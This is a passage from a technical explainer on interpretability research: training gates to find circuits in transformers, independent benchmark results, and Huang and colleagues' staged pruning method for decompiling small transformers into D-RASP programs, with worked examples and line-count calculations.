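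| Partly open draws when that number is 0 | 66% | 25% |
| Partly open draws when that number is 3 | 19% | 4.5% |
| What the gradient estimates | change in average loss over all draws, including partly open ones | difference between keeping and removing the edge |

The gradient of a hard concrete gate is accurate for the models sampled during training, but many of those models contain half-open edges, which the final circuit can't have. Li and Janson think hard concrete gates work because their intermediate draws happen to roughly approximate the uniform average that UGS is designed to estimate. They support this explanation by argument and by UGS's better results, but they don't test it separately.

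UGS found a 385-edge IOI circuit less than half the size of a comparable ACDC circuit. On both IOI and war dates, under all four types of ablation, UGS had a better trade-off between size and divergence than ACDC, EAP, and Li and Janson's own version of hard concrete gates on edges. Bhaskar and colleagues' implementation of those gates did no better than Li and Janson's. Training UGS took one to two hours on an A100 GPU, about as long as running ACDC.

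### What researchers have done since 2024

The methods' inventors ran the comparisons above. *MIB*, a later independent test, was less favourable to UGS. It ranks a model's edges with each method, builds circuits of several sizes from the ranking, and measures the share of the model's logit difference that each circuit recovers. The score is the average distance of this share from 1 across circuit sizes, so zero is best, and a random ranking scores about 0.75.

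| Task and model | UGS | EAP | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

On Qwen-2.5, the best scores came from a version of integrated gradients. UGS has no scores on the larger Gemma and Llama models because it needed too much memory. The scoring may put UGS at some disadvantage, since it uses logit differences while UGS trains on KL divergence, and it requires a ranking at every size while a training run targets a single size. Even so, the results don't support a general claim that trained gates beat attribution scores.

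*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) is more positive, concluding that methods that optimise all edges together tend to outperform heuristic ones. It cites DiscoGP, which is not among *MIB*'s baselines, as reporting the best performance. DiscoGP samples its gates from the distribution used in the first step of the hard concrete method, then rounds them to 0 or 1 and uses the straight-through estimator for the gradients.

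*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) and *CircuitTree* (2026) apply DiscoGP to speech models. *CircuitTree* extracts circuits for 15 vowels and 24 consonants from the HuBERT model.

Gao and colleagues also use hard gates throughout training. Each node has a parameter between −1 and 1, and a step function turns it into a 0 or 1 every time the model runs. At every loss level they tried, the resulting circuits were much smaller than those found using attribution scores. They ran 256 pruning jobs, in 32 rounds of eight, to find good training settings. Huang and colleagues base their gate training on Li and Janson's.

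### What to watch in training

Some gates may end training neither clearly open nor clearly closed. With hard concrete gates, Li and Janson found many parameters still near zero after 10,000 batches, compared with only a handful with UGS. In their case, including or excluding the corresponding edges generally made no difference to performance. If the circuit's size or divergence changes a lot between final thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, training has not clearly determined which edges to keep.

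Gradients become scarce as well as noisy. In UGS, only uniform draws provide information about how an edge affects the divergence. In a batch of 60 runs, an edge with θ = 0.7 gets about 13 of these draws, but one with θ = 0.99 or 0.01 averages fewer than one and gets none in more than half of batches. If training closes an edge by mistake, the edge therefore has few chances to reopen. Li and Janson repeat each prompt with different gates, which helps separate the effect of the gates from that of the prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues switched off dropout because it made the optimisation noisier, and Gao and colleagues limit the size of each gradient.

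The rounded circuit can also behave differently from the models sampled during training. Suppose two interchangeable edges both have gates of 0.5, and the receiver works well with half of each signal. A threshold of 0.6 removes both edges, so the receiver loses a signal it had in every model with half-open gates. A low training loss can't rule this out, so the reported divergence should be measured on the final circuit with hard gates, using held-out prompts. Straight-through methods avoid this mismatch in the forward pass, but their gradients are biased.

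The result can also depend on the gates' starting values. Li and Janson got worse circuits from random starting values because the final circuits stayed too close to the random start. Equal starting values avoid that bias, but they don't favor any redundant edge over another. In the earlier example with redundant edges A and B and a penalty of 0.05, both gates would rise together until θ reached about 0.98, where each edge's benefit equals its penalty. This balance is unstable because if B's gate rises slightly further, A's benefit falls below its penalty and A's gate starts to close, which increases B's benefit. Sampling noise therefore determines which edge survives.

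Bhaskar and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The resulting circuits had nearly the same sparsity and divergence across seeds, but their edges differed. The number of edges two circuits shared, divided by the number that appeared in either one, was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, two circuits of 800 edges each would share 600. Stable divergence across seeds is therefore no evidence that the edges are stable, and anyone who wants to interpret a particular edge should check whether it survives in several runs.

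## How large a transformer becomes when written out as a program

A circuit shows which connections survive pruning, but a person still has to work out what each component does with its input. Huang and colleagues extract programs instead, mainly for generality. They describe these programs as universal algorithms that don't depend on a prompt template or an input length, whereas circuits often depend on both. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say in *CircuitKIT* that circuit discovery has largely stayed within a few standard tasks because matching prompts are hard to construct.

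To copy a string without repeated tokens, a model can find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Because that occurrence could be anywhere in the string, a graph with separate vertices for each position needs a connection from every position to the output, so longer strings need more connections. A program needs only one operation for this step, which finds the position whose preceding token matches the current one and retrieves the token there.

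A circuit whose gates are shared across positions isn't tied to a specific input length, so Huang and colleagues overstate the contrast with programs when they write that circuits are. Their own pruning begins with such gates. A program's firmer advantages are that it gives an operation for every part that remains and doesn't depend on which head or layer performs the operation. When they trained ten models with different random seeds to find the most frequent character in a string, they got seven different graphs after pruning but only one program. They found fewer distinct programs than graphs in four of eight tasks, although for sorting a single graph gave two programs.

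### RASP and D-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed the RASP language to describe what a transformer can compute without specifying its weights. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. Element-wise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Information moves between positions only through select followed by aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. For each position, aggregate then averages the values at the positions marked for it. If each position selects itself and everything before it, aggregating 10, 20 and 30 gives 10, 15 and 20.

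RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains that every RASP program still accepts an input of any length and returns an output of the same length. Huang and colleagues credit that paper with the conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task. To test whether trained models contain such programs, researchers need a way to extract them.

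Weiss and colleagues wrote their programs by hand. They also trained a transformer on a counting task, explicitly rewarding attention patterns like those of their program. It learned the patterns and reached 99.9% accuracy, which shows that a transformer can learn the program, but not that it would do so without that reward. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from trained models, but those models use the Discrete Transformer, an architecture designed to make this possible. Huang and colleagues start from ordinary GPT-2-style models.

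Their language, D-RASP, keeps the structure of RASP but allows arbitrary numerical scores in place of yes-or-no selections. A program begins with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a vector with a 1 for the token there and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and `pos` does the same for the position. Four operations build on them:

- **Select** takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A. The score for position i attending to position s is q(i)ᵀ A k(s). A second form uses only the key.
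- **Aggregate** adds the scores from any number of selects, turns them into attention weights with a softmax, and averages a variable with those weights.
- An **element-wise operation** applies any function to one or more variables, separately at each position.
- **Project** multiplies a variable by a matrix to give a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The program adds up the projected scores and applies a softmax to get its prediction. If a task allows several valid next tokens, it applies a sigmoid to each score instead.

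Suppose the input is "a b a", and a select uses `token` as both query and key, with the identity matrix as A. At the third position, the scores are 1, 0 and 1, because the first and third tokens match the current one. The softmax gives weights of about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, so aggregating `token` gives 0.84 for "a" and 0.16 for "b". In RASP, the same selection would give "b" no weight. Huang and colleagues multiply the matrices in their library of simple operations by 10,000, so that the softmax gives almost no weight to positions with lower scores.

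A restricted version of D-RASP can provably express exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a dialect that researchers use to study which tasks transformers can generalise to longer inputs. The restricted version doesn't use `pos`, rounds its values to a fixed precision, and limits the numbers allowed in its matrices. This equivalence connects the extracted programs to existing theory, but it doesn't cover programs that rely on `pos`.

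### A one-layer model in 13 lines

The smallest example in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* is a model with one layer and one attention head. Its full translation has 13 lines.

| Lines | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Select, with `token` or `pos` as the query and `token` or `pos` as the key | s1, s2, s3, s4 |
| 5 | Aggregate `token`, with scores s1 + s2 + s3 + s4 | a1 |
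| 6 | Aggregate `pos`, with the same scores | a2 |
| 7 | Element-wise operation on `token`, `pos`, a1 and a2 | m |
| 8–12 | Project each of `token`, `pos`, a1, a2 and m | five sets of token scores |
| 13 | Add the five sets and apply a softmax | prediction |

There are four selects because the head's query and key each contain information about both the token and the position. In the original model, the residual stream starts as E·token + P·pos, where E and P are the token and position embedding matrices. The query and key are each computed from such a sum, so their product expands into four terms, one for each select.

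For the select with `token` as the query and `pos` as the key, the matrix is EᵀQᵀKP, where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each position. Each entry measures how strongly a given token is biased towards attending to a given position, so a person can read the matrix directly. The multiplication sums over the model's hidden dimensions, which usually have no individual meaning, so they don't appear in the result.

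Huang and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any GPT-2-style transformer whose layer normalisations are exactly linear. The proof proceeds layer by layer and shows that the residual stream is always a sum of program variables, each multiplied by a known matrix:

1. At the input, the variables are `token` and `pos`, with matrices E and P.
2. In each attention head, multiplying out the query and key gives one select for every pair of variables. Their sum is exactly the head's original attention score.
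3. The head applies the same attention weights to everything in the stream. Averaging each variable separately and adding the results therefore gives the head's original output.
4. The MLP becomes an element-wise operation that recombines the variables into the residual stream and applies the original MLP function. Its output is a new variable.
5. After the last layer, the unembedding acts on each term of the sum separately, which gives one project line per variable.

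Before any pruning, the resulting program has exactly the same outputs as the transformer, but it doesn't necessarily explain them. The element-wise operation may contain the original MLP as an unexplained function, and the select matrices may have no obvious pattern. The proof also gives one particular program, which may be far longer than the shortest one with the same behaviour.

### How unfolding multiplies the variables

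In the 13-line program, the head took two variables and produced two more, a1 and a2. A head in the next layer would aggregate all five variables available by then (`token`, `pos`, a1, a2 and m) and produce five more. One of these would contain token information that had passed through both heads. In general, unfolding the model gives a separate variable to each path that starts at an input or an MLP output and passes through a sequence of heads.

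The number of paths grows quickly because at every layer a signal can either skip attention or pass through one of the heads. With four heads, that gives five options per layer, so `token` alone has 5⁴ = 625 paths through a four-layer model. The program represents each path separately instead of combining them all into one vector, as the residual stream does.

Using a separate select for each pair of query and key inputs allows more precise pruning than a component graph does. Suppose a head should compare tokens with tokens and positions with positions, but never a token with a position. A program can express this by keeping two of the four selects. In a component graph, the token and position embeddings each need edges into both the query and the key, so all four combinations remain.

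MLPs add more variables. Huang and colleagues try to split each MLP into a sum of separate functions, one for each incoming variable. When they do this, every variable also produces a copy that has passed through the MLP, which doubles the number of variables in that layer.

### Counting the lines

Let H be the number of heads per layer and V the number of variables entering a layer. The model starts with V = 2. With split MLPs, each layer adds the following lines:

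- H · V² selects, because each head needs one for every pair of query and key variables.
- H · V aggregates, because each head averages every variable.
- (1 + H) · V element-wise operations, one for each original variable and each new one from the heads.

The layer therefore adds H(V² + V) + (1 + H)V lines and passes on 2(1 + H)V variables. The program ends with one project line per variable, one bias line and one prediction line. The 13-line example omits the bias line, so this method counts 14 lines for the same model with its MLP left whole.

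With four heads, V grows by a factor of ten in every layer:

| Layer | Variables entering | Selects | Aggregates | Element-wise operations | Variables leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

A one-layer model's program has 56 lines, made up of 16 + 8 + 10 = 34 from the layer, 20 project lines and the last two. A four-layer model's program has 16,201,616 lines, and all but 40,000 of them are selects. Huang and colleagues trained models of both sizes to find the most frequent character in a string, and pruning reduced each program to three lines.

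The component graphs of these models are far smaller. Huang and colleagues define them much as Conmy and colleagues do, except that the token and position embeddings are separate senders. The one-layer model has 37 edges, of which 24 lead into the heads' queries, keys and values, 6 into the MLP and 7 into the output. Counted the same way, the four-layer model has 532. Going from one layer to four multiplies the number of edges by about 14 and the number of program lines by about 289,000. The larger model has roughly 30,000 program lines for every edge.

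Huang and colleagues decompile models with at most four layers, but the same arithmetic can be applied to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. V would grow by a factor of 26 in each layer, and the program would have about 6.5 × 10³² lines. The component graph would have 32,936 edges. That is 445 more than the earlier total, because separating the two embeddings adds one edge into each receiving vertex.

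### Depth, heads and MLP splitting

Nearly all the lines are selects in the last layer, so the total for a model with L layers is roughly

4H · [2(1 + H)]^(2(L − 1))

Depth appears in the exponent and has by far the largest effect on the program's length. With four heads, each further layer multiplies the length by about 100. Doubling the depth from four layers to eight would lengthen the program from 16 million lines to about 1.6 × 10¹⁵.

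The number of heads, H, matters less because at a fixed depth the program's length grows only as a power of H, about the seventh in a four-layer model. Doubling the heads from four to eight in that model would give 1.09 billion lines, about 67 times as many.

Splitting the MLPs makes the program for the four-layer, four-head model about 49 times longer. Without splitting, each MLP adds only one line and one variable, and the program has 331,700 lines. Its length still grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of about 25 per layer. The program for GPT-2 small would be unmanageable even with the MLPs left whole, at about 1.7 × 10²⁶ lines.

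The model's hidden width doesn't appear in the formula. A wider model has larger Q, K, E and P matrices, but they still multiply together into one matrix per select. Earlier translations of transformers into formal logic usually use a separate formula for each dimension of the residual stream, so a model of width 256 needs 16 times as many formulas as one of width 16. Huang and colleagues trained a model of width 256 to find the most frequent character and one of width 16 to find the more frequent of two bits. The two decompiled programs had the same structure. Width still affects how much memory a program needs, because the output of an unexplained MLP is a vector as wide as the model.

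### What would go wrong with a gate on every line

The obvious way to prune the program would be to give each line a gate and train all the gates together. This would be easy for the one-layer model. The four-layer model would need 16 million gates, which could still be stored but would be much harder to train.

Memory would run out first. Each select produces a table with a score for every pair of positions, which is 22,500 numbers for a sequence of 150 tokens. At four bytes per number, the tables for all 16 million selects would take about 1.5 terabytes for a single input, and Huang and colleagues train on batches of 120. Recomputing the tables when needed, instead of storing them, would save memory but take longer.

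Each forward pass would also take far more computation. The four-layer model normally runs each of its 16 heads once per input. Huang and colleagues instead run a head once for every signal entering its value input, so that they get each path's output separately. In the fully unfolded model, this would take 8,888 head runs, one for each aggregate. The split MLPs would need 11,110 runs instead of four. Testing the lines one at a time, as ACDC does with edges, would require up to 16 million of these larger passes.

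Even with enough hardware, the gradients would be very noisy. Each head in the fourth layer sums the scores from four million selects. If every gate had Li and Janson's starting probability of about 0.73, and the four million terms were similar in size and varied independently, the random opening and closing of gates would make the head's score fluctuate by about 800 times the size of a single term. The effect of any one line would then be very hard to detect.

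Uniform gradient sampling assumes that partly open gates interfere little with each other, which would also be much less plausible in the full program. At the same starting values, about 100 of the 532 edges in the component graph would be partly open in each run, compared with about 3.2 million lines in the full program.

Training could not begin for GPT-2 small, because storing one four-byte number per gate would take about 2.6 × 10³³ bytes. Huang and colleagues therefore prune large groups of lines together first, then unfold only the parts that remain.

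## Pruning in stages so that the whole program is never written out

Huang and colleagues prune three graphs in turn, each more detailed than the last. The first is the ordinary component graph, in which one edge stands for a large group of program lines. They then unfold the surviving edges into paths and prune the paths. Finally, they split each head's attention score into products of queries and keys, and prune these. Each stage starts from what the previous one kept, so the graph can stay small while its parts become more specific.

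In the four-layer model with four heads per layer, the edge from one first-layer head to the value input of one second-layer head carries two variables, the token and position information that the first head gathered. Later layers copy and transform these, and by the fourth layer 40 of the 2,000 variables have passed along this edge. Closing it reduces the selects in that layer from 4 · 2,000² to 4 · 1,960², which removes 633,600 lines. Closing the edge from the same first-layer head to the second-layer head's query input removes only 40 selects, because a query affects where a head attends but creates no new variables.

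### Stage 1: components

Huang and colleagues put a gate on each of the 532 edges in this model's component graph and use uniform gradient sampling to minimise

E[ KL( M(X) ‖ M(X; a, α) ) ] + λ · Σ θ

As before, M(X) is the original model's output, and M(X; a, α) is the model's output with gate values α and replacement constants a. The sum of the edge probabilities θ is the expected number of edges kept.

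This objective omits the extra penalty that Li and Janson place on vertices with few surviving edges. Huang and colleagues say only that the penalty didn't seem important in preliminary experiments. It could also lead to longer programs, because it favours circuits that concentrate their edges on a few components, and these can have more paths to unfold. For example, a head with three edges into its value input and three edges out has nine paths running through it, while a head with five edges in and one out has the same number of edges but only five paths.

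Each sending vertex has one replacement constant for all receivers and positions, as in the circuits of Li and Janson. However, Li and Janson leave the first position unchanged, while Huang and colleagues describe replacing the whole sequence. This small difference is useful in stage 2.

They illustrate the stages with a model that has two layers and one head per layer. Its component graph has 32 edges, and in the example stage 1 leaves ten:

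| Receiving vertex | Inputs after stage 1 |
|---|---|
| Head 1, query | position |
| Head 1, key | position |
| Head 1, value | token |
| MLP 1 | token, head 1 |
| Head 2, query | MLP 1 |
| Head 2, key | MLP 1 |
| Head 2, value | head 1, MLP 1 |
| MLP 2 | none |
| Output | head 2 |

MLP 2 has lost all its inputs and its edge to the output, so it plays no further part. The graph shows that head 2 uses the output of MLP 1, which receives both the current token and whatever head 1 retrieved. The graph doesn't show which of these inputs head 2 depends on, or whether its query, key and value depend on different ones.

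### Making layer normalisation linear

Separating these signals requires a change to the model. Before a component uses the residual stream, layer normalisation rescales it:

(x − mean of x) / √(variance of x + ε) · γ + β

The mean and variance are those of the numbers in the vector x, γ and β are trained parameters, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, but dividing by the square root of the variance isn't, because the variance depends on every signal in the stream at once.

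Suppose two signals, (1, −1) and (3, −3), add up to (4, −4). If we ignore ε, γ and β, layer normalisation divides the sum by 4 and returns (1, −1). If we normalise the two signals separately, each becomes (1, −1) and the total is (2, −2), twice the correct value. How much each signal contributes also depends on the other. The second signal contributes (0.75, −0.75) while the first is present, but (1, −1) once the first is removed.

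The linear layer norm assumption is that a fixed factor can replace the division with negligible change to the model's output:

(x − mean of x) · γ′ + β

With a factor of 1/4 in the example, the signals contribute (0.25, −0.25) and (0.75, −0.75), and neither contribution depends on whether the other signal is present. Their sum is correct for this input. On another input whose signals add up to (2, −2), the same factor would give (0.5, −0.5), where true layer normalisation gives (1, −1). The assumption therefore holds if the variance changes little between inputs and positions, or if the difference has little effect on later components.

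Huang and colleagues train these factors during stage 1, together with the gates and the replacement constants. Gradients are already available, so this needs no separate procedure. Each receiving vertex has one trained number in place of the variance term, for a total of 53 in the four-layer model. In the linear version, the query, key and value of each head can therefore have different factors, whereas in the original all heads in a layer receive the same normalised vector. After training, the linear map can be multiplied into the query, key, value and MLP matrices, so it adds no operation to the program.

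Huang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baroni and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to do without true layer normalisation and found little loss in performance. That is encouraging, but fine-tuning lets the model's other weights adapt. Huang and colleagues leave those weights unchanged in stage 1, so the model has to work with fixed factors as it is.

The practical test is whether any stage 1 run reaches 90% match accuracy with linear layer normalisation. The test also involves pruning, and removed edges could cause a failure, so the search includes negative values of λ, which reward the model for keeping edges. If match accuracy stays low even then, the linear layer normalisation is the more likely cause.

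Stage 1 would work without the assumption, since ordinary circuit discovery keeps layer normalisation as it is. Huang and colleagues also run a separate "stage 0" with the original layer normalisation to see how sparse a component graph could be, but they use it only for comparison. The later stages do need the assumption, and in their conference slides they list it as a condition for applying the method at all.

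### Stage 2: paths

With linear layer normalisation, a head's output splits into a sum over its value inputs, because the head averages all of them with the same attention weights:

Head(query, key, v₁ + v₂) = Head(query, key, v₁) + Head(query, key, v₂)

The queries and keys keep all their inputs in both terms on the right, so the attention weights don't change. Each term is the contribution of one path and takes one run of the head. The number of runs depends on how many value inputs remain after stage 1, so unfolding is practical now but would not have been at the start.

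The method rewrites the graph from the earliest layer to the latest. If a head's value receives n signals, the method replaces the head with n senders, each of which carries one signal through the head. Each later vertex that received the head's output now has n incoming edges instead of one, each with its own gate. Each new sender also gets its own replacement constant.

#### The bias at each receiving vertex

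A head adds fixed vectors, called biases, to its values and to its output, so running it three times would add them three times. Huang and colleagues therefore set these biases to zero during the repeated runs and train one new bias for each receiving vertex, which they always add to that vertex's input.

The new bias also has to account for the β terms of earlier layer normalisations and, most importantly, the replacement constants of everything that stage 1 removed. A single vector can do this because attention weights sum to one, so a head that averages the same constant over all positions returns that constant, wherever it attends. The head's output matrix then turns it into another constant, which the next receiver can include in its own bias. A single vector wouldn't be enough if the replacement differed at the first position, because the result would then depend on how much the head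 attended there. Using one constant for the whole sequence avoids this problem, although Huang and colleagues don't give this as their reason.

The bias has no gate and replaces no signal from the current graph, so they don't count it as an ablation.

#### Splitting an MLP

A head is linear in its value input, but an MLP is nonlinear, so its output doesn't divide into contributions from its inputs in the same way. An MLP that receives three variables might depend on any combination of them, which makes it hard to read. Huang and colleagues try to replace it with a sum of new MLPs that each receive one variable:

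f(v₁, v₂, v₃) ≈ f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂) + f₃(v₃)

The new MLPs are fitted to recover the original model's final output. Each becomes part of a path in the graph, so training can remove each MLP separately.

This can't work for every function. Suppose an MLP outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. For the sum f₁(v₁) + f₂(v₂) to be right in the three cases with output 0, we need

f₁(0) + f₂(0) = 0, f₁(1) + f₂(0) = 0 and f₁(0) + f₂(1) = 0

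Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives f₁(1) + f₂(1) = 0, but the correct output for that case is 1. So no choice of f₁ and f₂ gives the correct output in every case, however large the new MLPs are.

For some models, the split version often disagreed with the original no matter how many edges were open, so Huang and colleagues kept those MLPs whole. One such model copies strings in which single tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens don't. Its first MLP combines the current token and the two before it into one joint variable, which a sum can't express. But splitting usually succeeded, and 88% of the MLP operations in the published programs have a single path as input.

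Training creates the new MLPs, whereas the rest of pruning only selects computations the model already contains. The new MLPs need not work internally like the original MLP. If the split model matches the original's predictions, separate functions are enough to produce them, but the original MLP may still combine its inputs in ways that seldom affect the final answer.

#### The example after unfolding

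In the two-layer example, head 2's value received both head 1 and MLP 1. Head 1 now appears as the path from the token through head 1. MLP 1 becomes two paths, because it had two inputs and splitting gives each one its own MLP. Stage 2 therefore starts with 15 edges and leaves 11:

| Receiving vertex | Start of stage 2 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, query | position | position |
| Head 1, key | position | position |
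| Head 1, value | token | token |
| MLP 1 | token; token → head 1 | both |
| Head 2, query | token → MLP 1; token → head 1 → MLP 1 | both |
| Head 2, key | token → MLP 1; token → head 1 → MLP 1 | both |
| Head 2, value | token → head 1; token → MLP 1; token → head 1 → MLP 1 | token → head 1 → MLP 1 |
| Output | token → head 1 → head 2; token → MLP 1 → head 2; token → head 1 → MLP 1 → head 2 | token → head 1 → MLP 1 → head 2 |

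Huang and colleagues' list for the start of this stage omits the path from the token through MLP 1 to head 2's value, and its continuation to the output. The table includes both because their rule for rewriting the graph produces them. The omission doesn't affect the result, because the path does not survive pruning.

Stage 1 could not have separated the three value paths. MLP 1 had only one edge to head 2's value, so the gate on that edge could only keep or remove both paths through MLP 1 together. The graph now shows that head 2 outputs information that head 1 retrieved and MLP 1 then processed.

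### Stage 3: products of queries and keys

The query and key of head 2 still have two paths each. If we write the query as q₁ + q₂ and the key as k₁ + k₂, and leave out the matrices between them, the attention score expands into four products, as it did in the one-layer program:

(q₁ + q₂) · (k₁ + k₂) = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

In stage 2, removing q₁ would have removed the first two products together. Huang and colleagues now give each product its own gate, with the same setting for every pair of input positions. They leave the edges into values, MLPs and the output unchanged.

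#### Why the replacement is zero

Elsewhere the method replaces a closed edge with a trained constant, but here it uses zero because of the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. Adding the same amount to every key's score for a given query position leaves the weights unchanged. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 7 and 6.

If we remove the information in k₁ by replacing it with a constant c, the product q₁·c may vary with the query position but is the same for every key. The softmax cancels this shared term, so no choice of c can do better than zero.

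Replacing the query with a constant has a different result. The product c·k₁ still varies from key to key, so it can make the head prefer certain tokens or positions whatever the current token is. If the method simply set a product to zero, the model would lose such a preference along with the comparison between query and key. Huang and colleagues therefore add a key-only term for each key path:

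score = Σ θᵣ · qᵣ·kᵣ + Σ θᵤ · bᵤ·kᵤ + causal mask

The first sum runs over the pairs of query and key paths, and the second over the key paths alone. Each bᵤ is a trained vector that takes the place of a query. Like the products, the key-only terms have gates, and each bᵤ trains only on runs in which its gate is fully open. The causal mask stops a position from attending to later ones. Query-only terms are unnecessary because the softmax would cancel them.

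Key-only terms also replace the query bias from stage 2. All the key paths shared that one bias vector, whereas each now has its own, which makes the model slightly more flexible.

#### The end of the example

At the start of stage 3, the two heads have eight terms that training can remove:

| Head | Query–key pairs | Key-only terms |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | (position, position) | position |
| Head 2 | (token → MLP 1, token → MLP 1) | token → MLP 1 |
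| | (token → MLP 1, token → head 1 → MLP 1) | token → head 1 → MLP 1 |
| | (token → head 1 → MLP 1, token → MLP 1) | |
| | (token → head 1 → MLP 1, token → head 1 → MLP 1) | |

The other five edges stay fixed: the token into head 1's value, the two inputs of MLP 1, the single path into head 2's value, and the single path into the output.

The published example ends here, before any of the eight terms has gone. To see what a finished graph might look like, suppose that training keeps only the pair (position, position) in head 1 and the pair (token → MLP 1, token → MLP 1) in head 2:

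| Receiving vertex | Inputs in this invented outcome |
|---|---|
| Head 1, attention score | (position, position) |
| Head 1, value | token |
| MLP 1 | token; token → head 1 |
| Head 2, attention score | (token → MLP 1, token → MLP 1) |
| Head 2, value | token → head 1 → MLP 1 |
| Output | token → head 1 → MLP 1 → head 2 |

Head 1 now selects by position alone and retrieves a token. Head 2 compares the current token with every token up to and including itself, then passes on what head 1 retrieved at the positions head 2 selects. A person would still have to inspect the matrices to learn which positions head 1 selects and which tokens head 2 matches. But the graph now corresponds to a program of nine lines, including one for the final bias, whereas unfolding the whole model with split MLPs would have given 132.

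### Training settings

Huang and colleagues use the same settings for every model and vary only λ. They say that the other settings usually had little effect in preliminary experiments.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Batch | 120 runs: 10 distinct inputs, 12 copies of each |
| Learning rate, replacement constants | 0.002 |
| Learning rate, gates | 0.1 |
| Learning rate, layer normalisation factors | 0.1 |
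| Limit on the gradient of the gate parameters | norm of 5 |
| Longest run in a stage | 5,000 steps |
| Early stop in stage 1 | no undecided gates for 1,000 steps |
| Early stop in stage 2 | no undecided gates for 500 steps |

Each input appears in 12 copies with different gate values, as in Li and Janson. A full run of 5,000 steps therefore covers at most 50,000 distinct inputs but 600,000 combinations of input and gate values.

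A gate counts as undecided if its parameter θ̃ lies between −1 and 1, which corresponds to a probability between 0.27 and 0.73. This standard is fairly loose, since an edge with a probability of 0.25 counts as decided even though it would still be fully or partly open in about a third of the runs. It is made stricter by requiring every gate to stay decided for hundreds of steps in a row, with the count restarting if any gate becomes undecided again.

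### Searching for λ

An edge in stage 1 may stand for thousands of program lines, while a product in stage 3 is exactly one line. Huang and colleagues therefore use separate penalties, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, and search for the value of each automatically. They want circuits of many sizes to choose from later.

They begin with the match accuracy of a model that has no heads or MLPs at all. This is a bigram model, meaning that it predicts the next token from the current one alone. It gives a lower limit on what a useful circuit should achieve. They divide the range between this baseline and perfect accuracy into ten equal intervals, and try to find a value of λ₁ for each:

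- If earlier runs have accuracies both above and below the target interval, the next λ₁ is the geometric mean of their penalties.
- If earlier runs lie on only one side, the next λ₁ is the nearest known penalty multiplied or divided by 5.

For example, suppose the baseline is 20%, so each interval is 8 percentage points wide. A run with λ₁ = 0.01 has 95% accuracy, and one with λ₁ = 0.05 has 60%. To reach the interval from 76% to 84%, the search tries √(0.01 × 0.05), or about 0.022. This geometric mean makes more sense than the ordinary average, 0.03, because useful penalties can differ by factors of ten or more. To reach an interval below 60%, the search would multiply 0.05 by 5 and try 0.25.

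The search ends when every interval contains a run or when it reaches a maximum number of runs. It almost always reaches the maximum first, so some intervals stay empty. This may mean that accuracy falls sharply at some penalty, with few stable circuits in between.

#### Keeping the efficient runs

Huang and colleagues then discard any run that another run beats on both size and accuracy. The remaining runs form the Pareto frontier. Take four invented runs:

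| Edges kept | Match accuracy | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 98% | yes |
| 30 | 93% | no |
| 25 | 95% | yes |
| 12 | 91% | yes |

We can discard the 30-edge circuit because the 25-edge circuit is both smaller and more accurate. None of the remaining three is both smaller and more accurate than another. Someone who wants the shortest explanation would choose the 12-edge circuit, and someone who wants the closest match would choose the 40-edge circuit.

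If no stage 1 run reaches 70% accuracy, even with a negative λ₁, they stop after stage 1. Otherwise, they select a handful of evenly spaced runs from the frontier and continue each in stage 2 with several values of λ₂, looking for accuracies close to that run's stage 1 accuracy. They then continue the efficient stage 2 runs in stage 3 with several values of λ₃. At the end, they report the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%.

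In *Decompiling Transformers*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues plot these frontiers on an interactive page, where each point represents one pruning run and links to the resulting program. Readers can compare the selected program with longer and shorter ones from the same model to help check whether the choice of λ has shaped the explanation.

### What the first cut can lose

Later stages never restore an edge, so if stage 1 closes an edge that carries one useful path among many useless ones, the useful path is lost. This can happen because the gate responds only to the combined effect of all the paths through the edge. Suppose that, in a partly pruned circuit, one path through an edge lowers the divergence by 0.10 nats and another raises it by 0.08. Together they lower it by only 0.02 nats, so training removes the edge if the penalty λ₁ is 0.05. With a separate gate for each path, training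 would have removed the harmful path and kept the useful one, whose benefit is twice the penalty.

Stage 1 can also keep the wrong edges when some are redundant. If two routes through the model work equally well, the penalty doesn't favor the one that will unfold into the shorter program, because it counts edges, and two circuits with the same number of edges can contain very different numbers of paths. Stage 1 may keep a route that has few edges in the component graph but needs an MLP that can't be split, and prune an alternative that needs no MLP.

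Some features of the procedure limit the damage. The search carries several stage 1 circuits forward, including larger ones from runs with a low λ₁, so a path that disappears in one run may survive in another. Later stages can also recover some accuracy by training new constants and biases. Huang and colleagues report recoveries in two models that had learned to recognise balanced brackets up to a limited depth. One model's match accuracy was slightly below 90% after stage 1 but later rose above 90%, and the other's was below 90% after stage 2 but recovered in stage 3.

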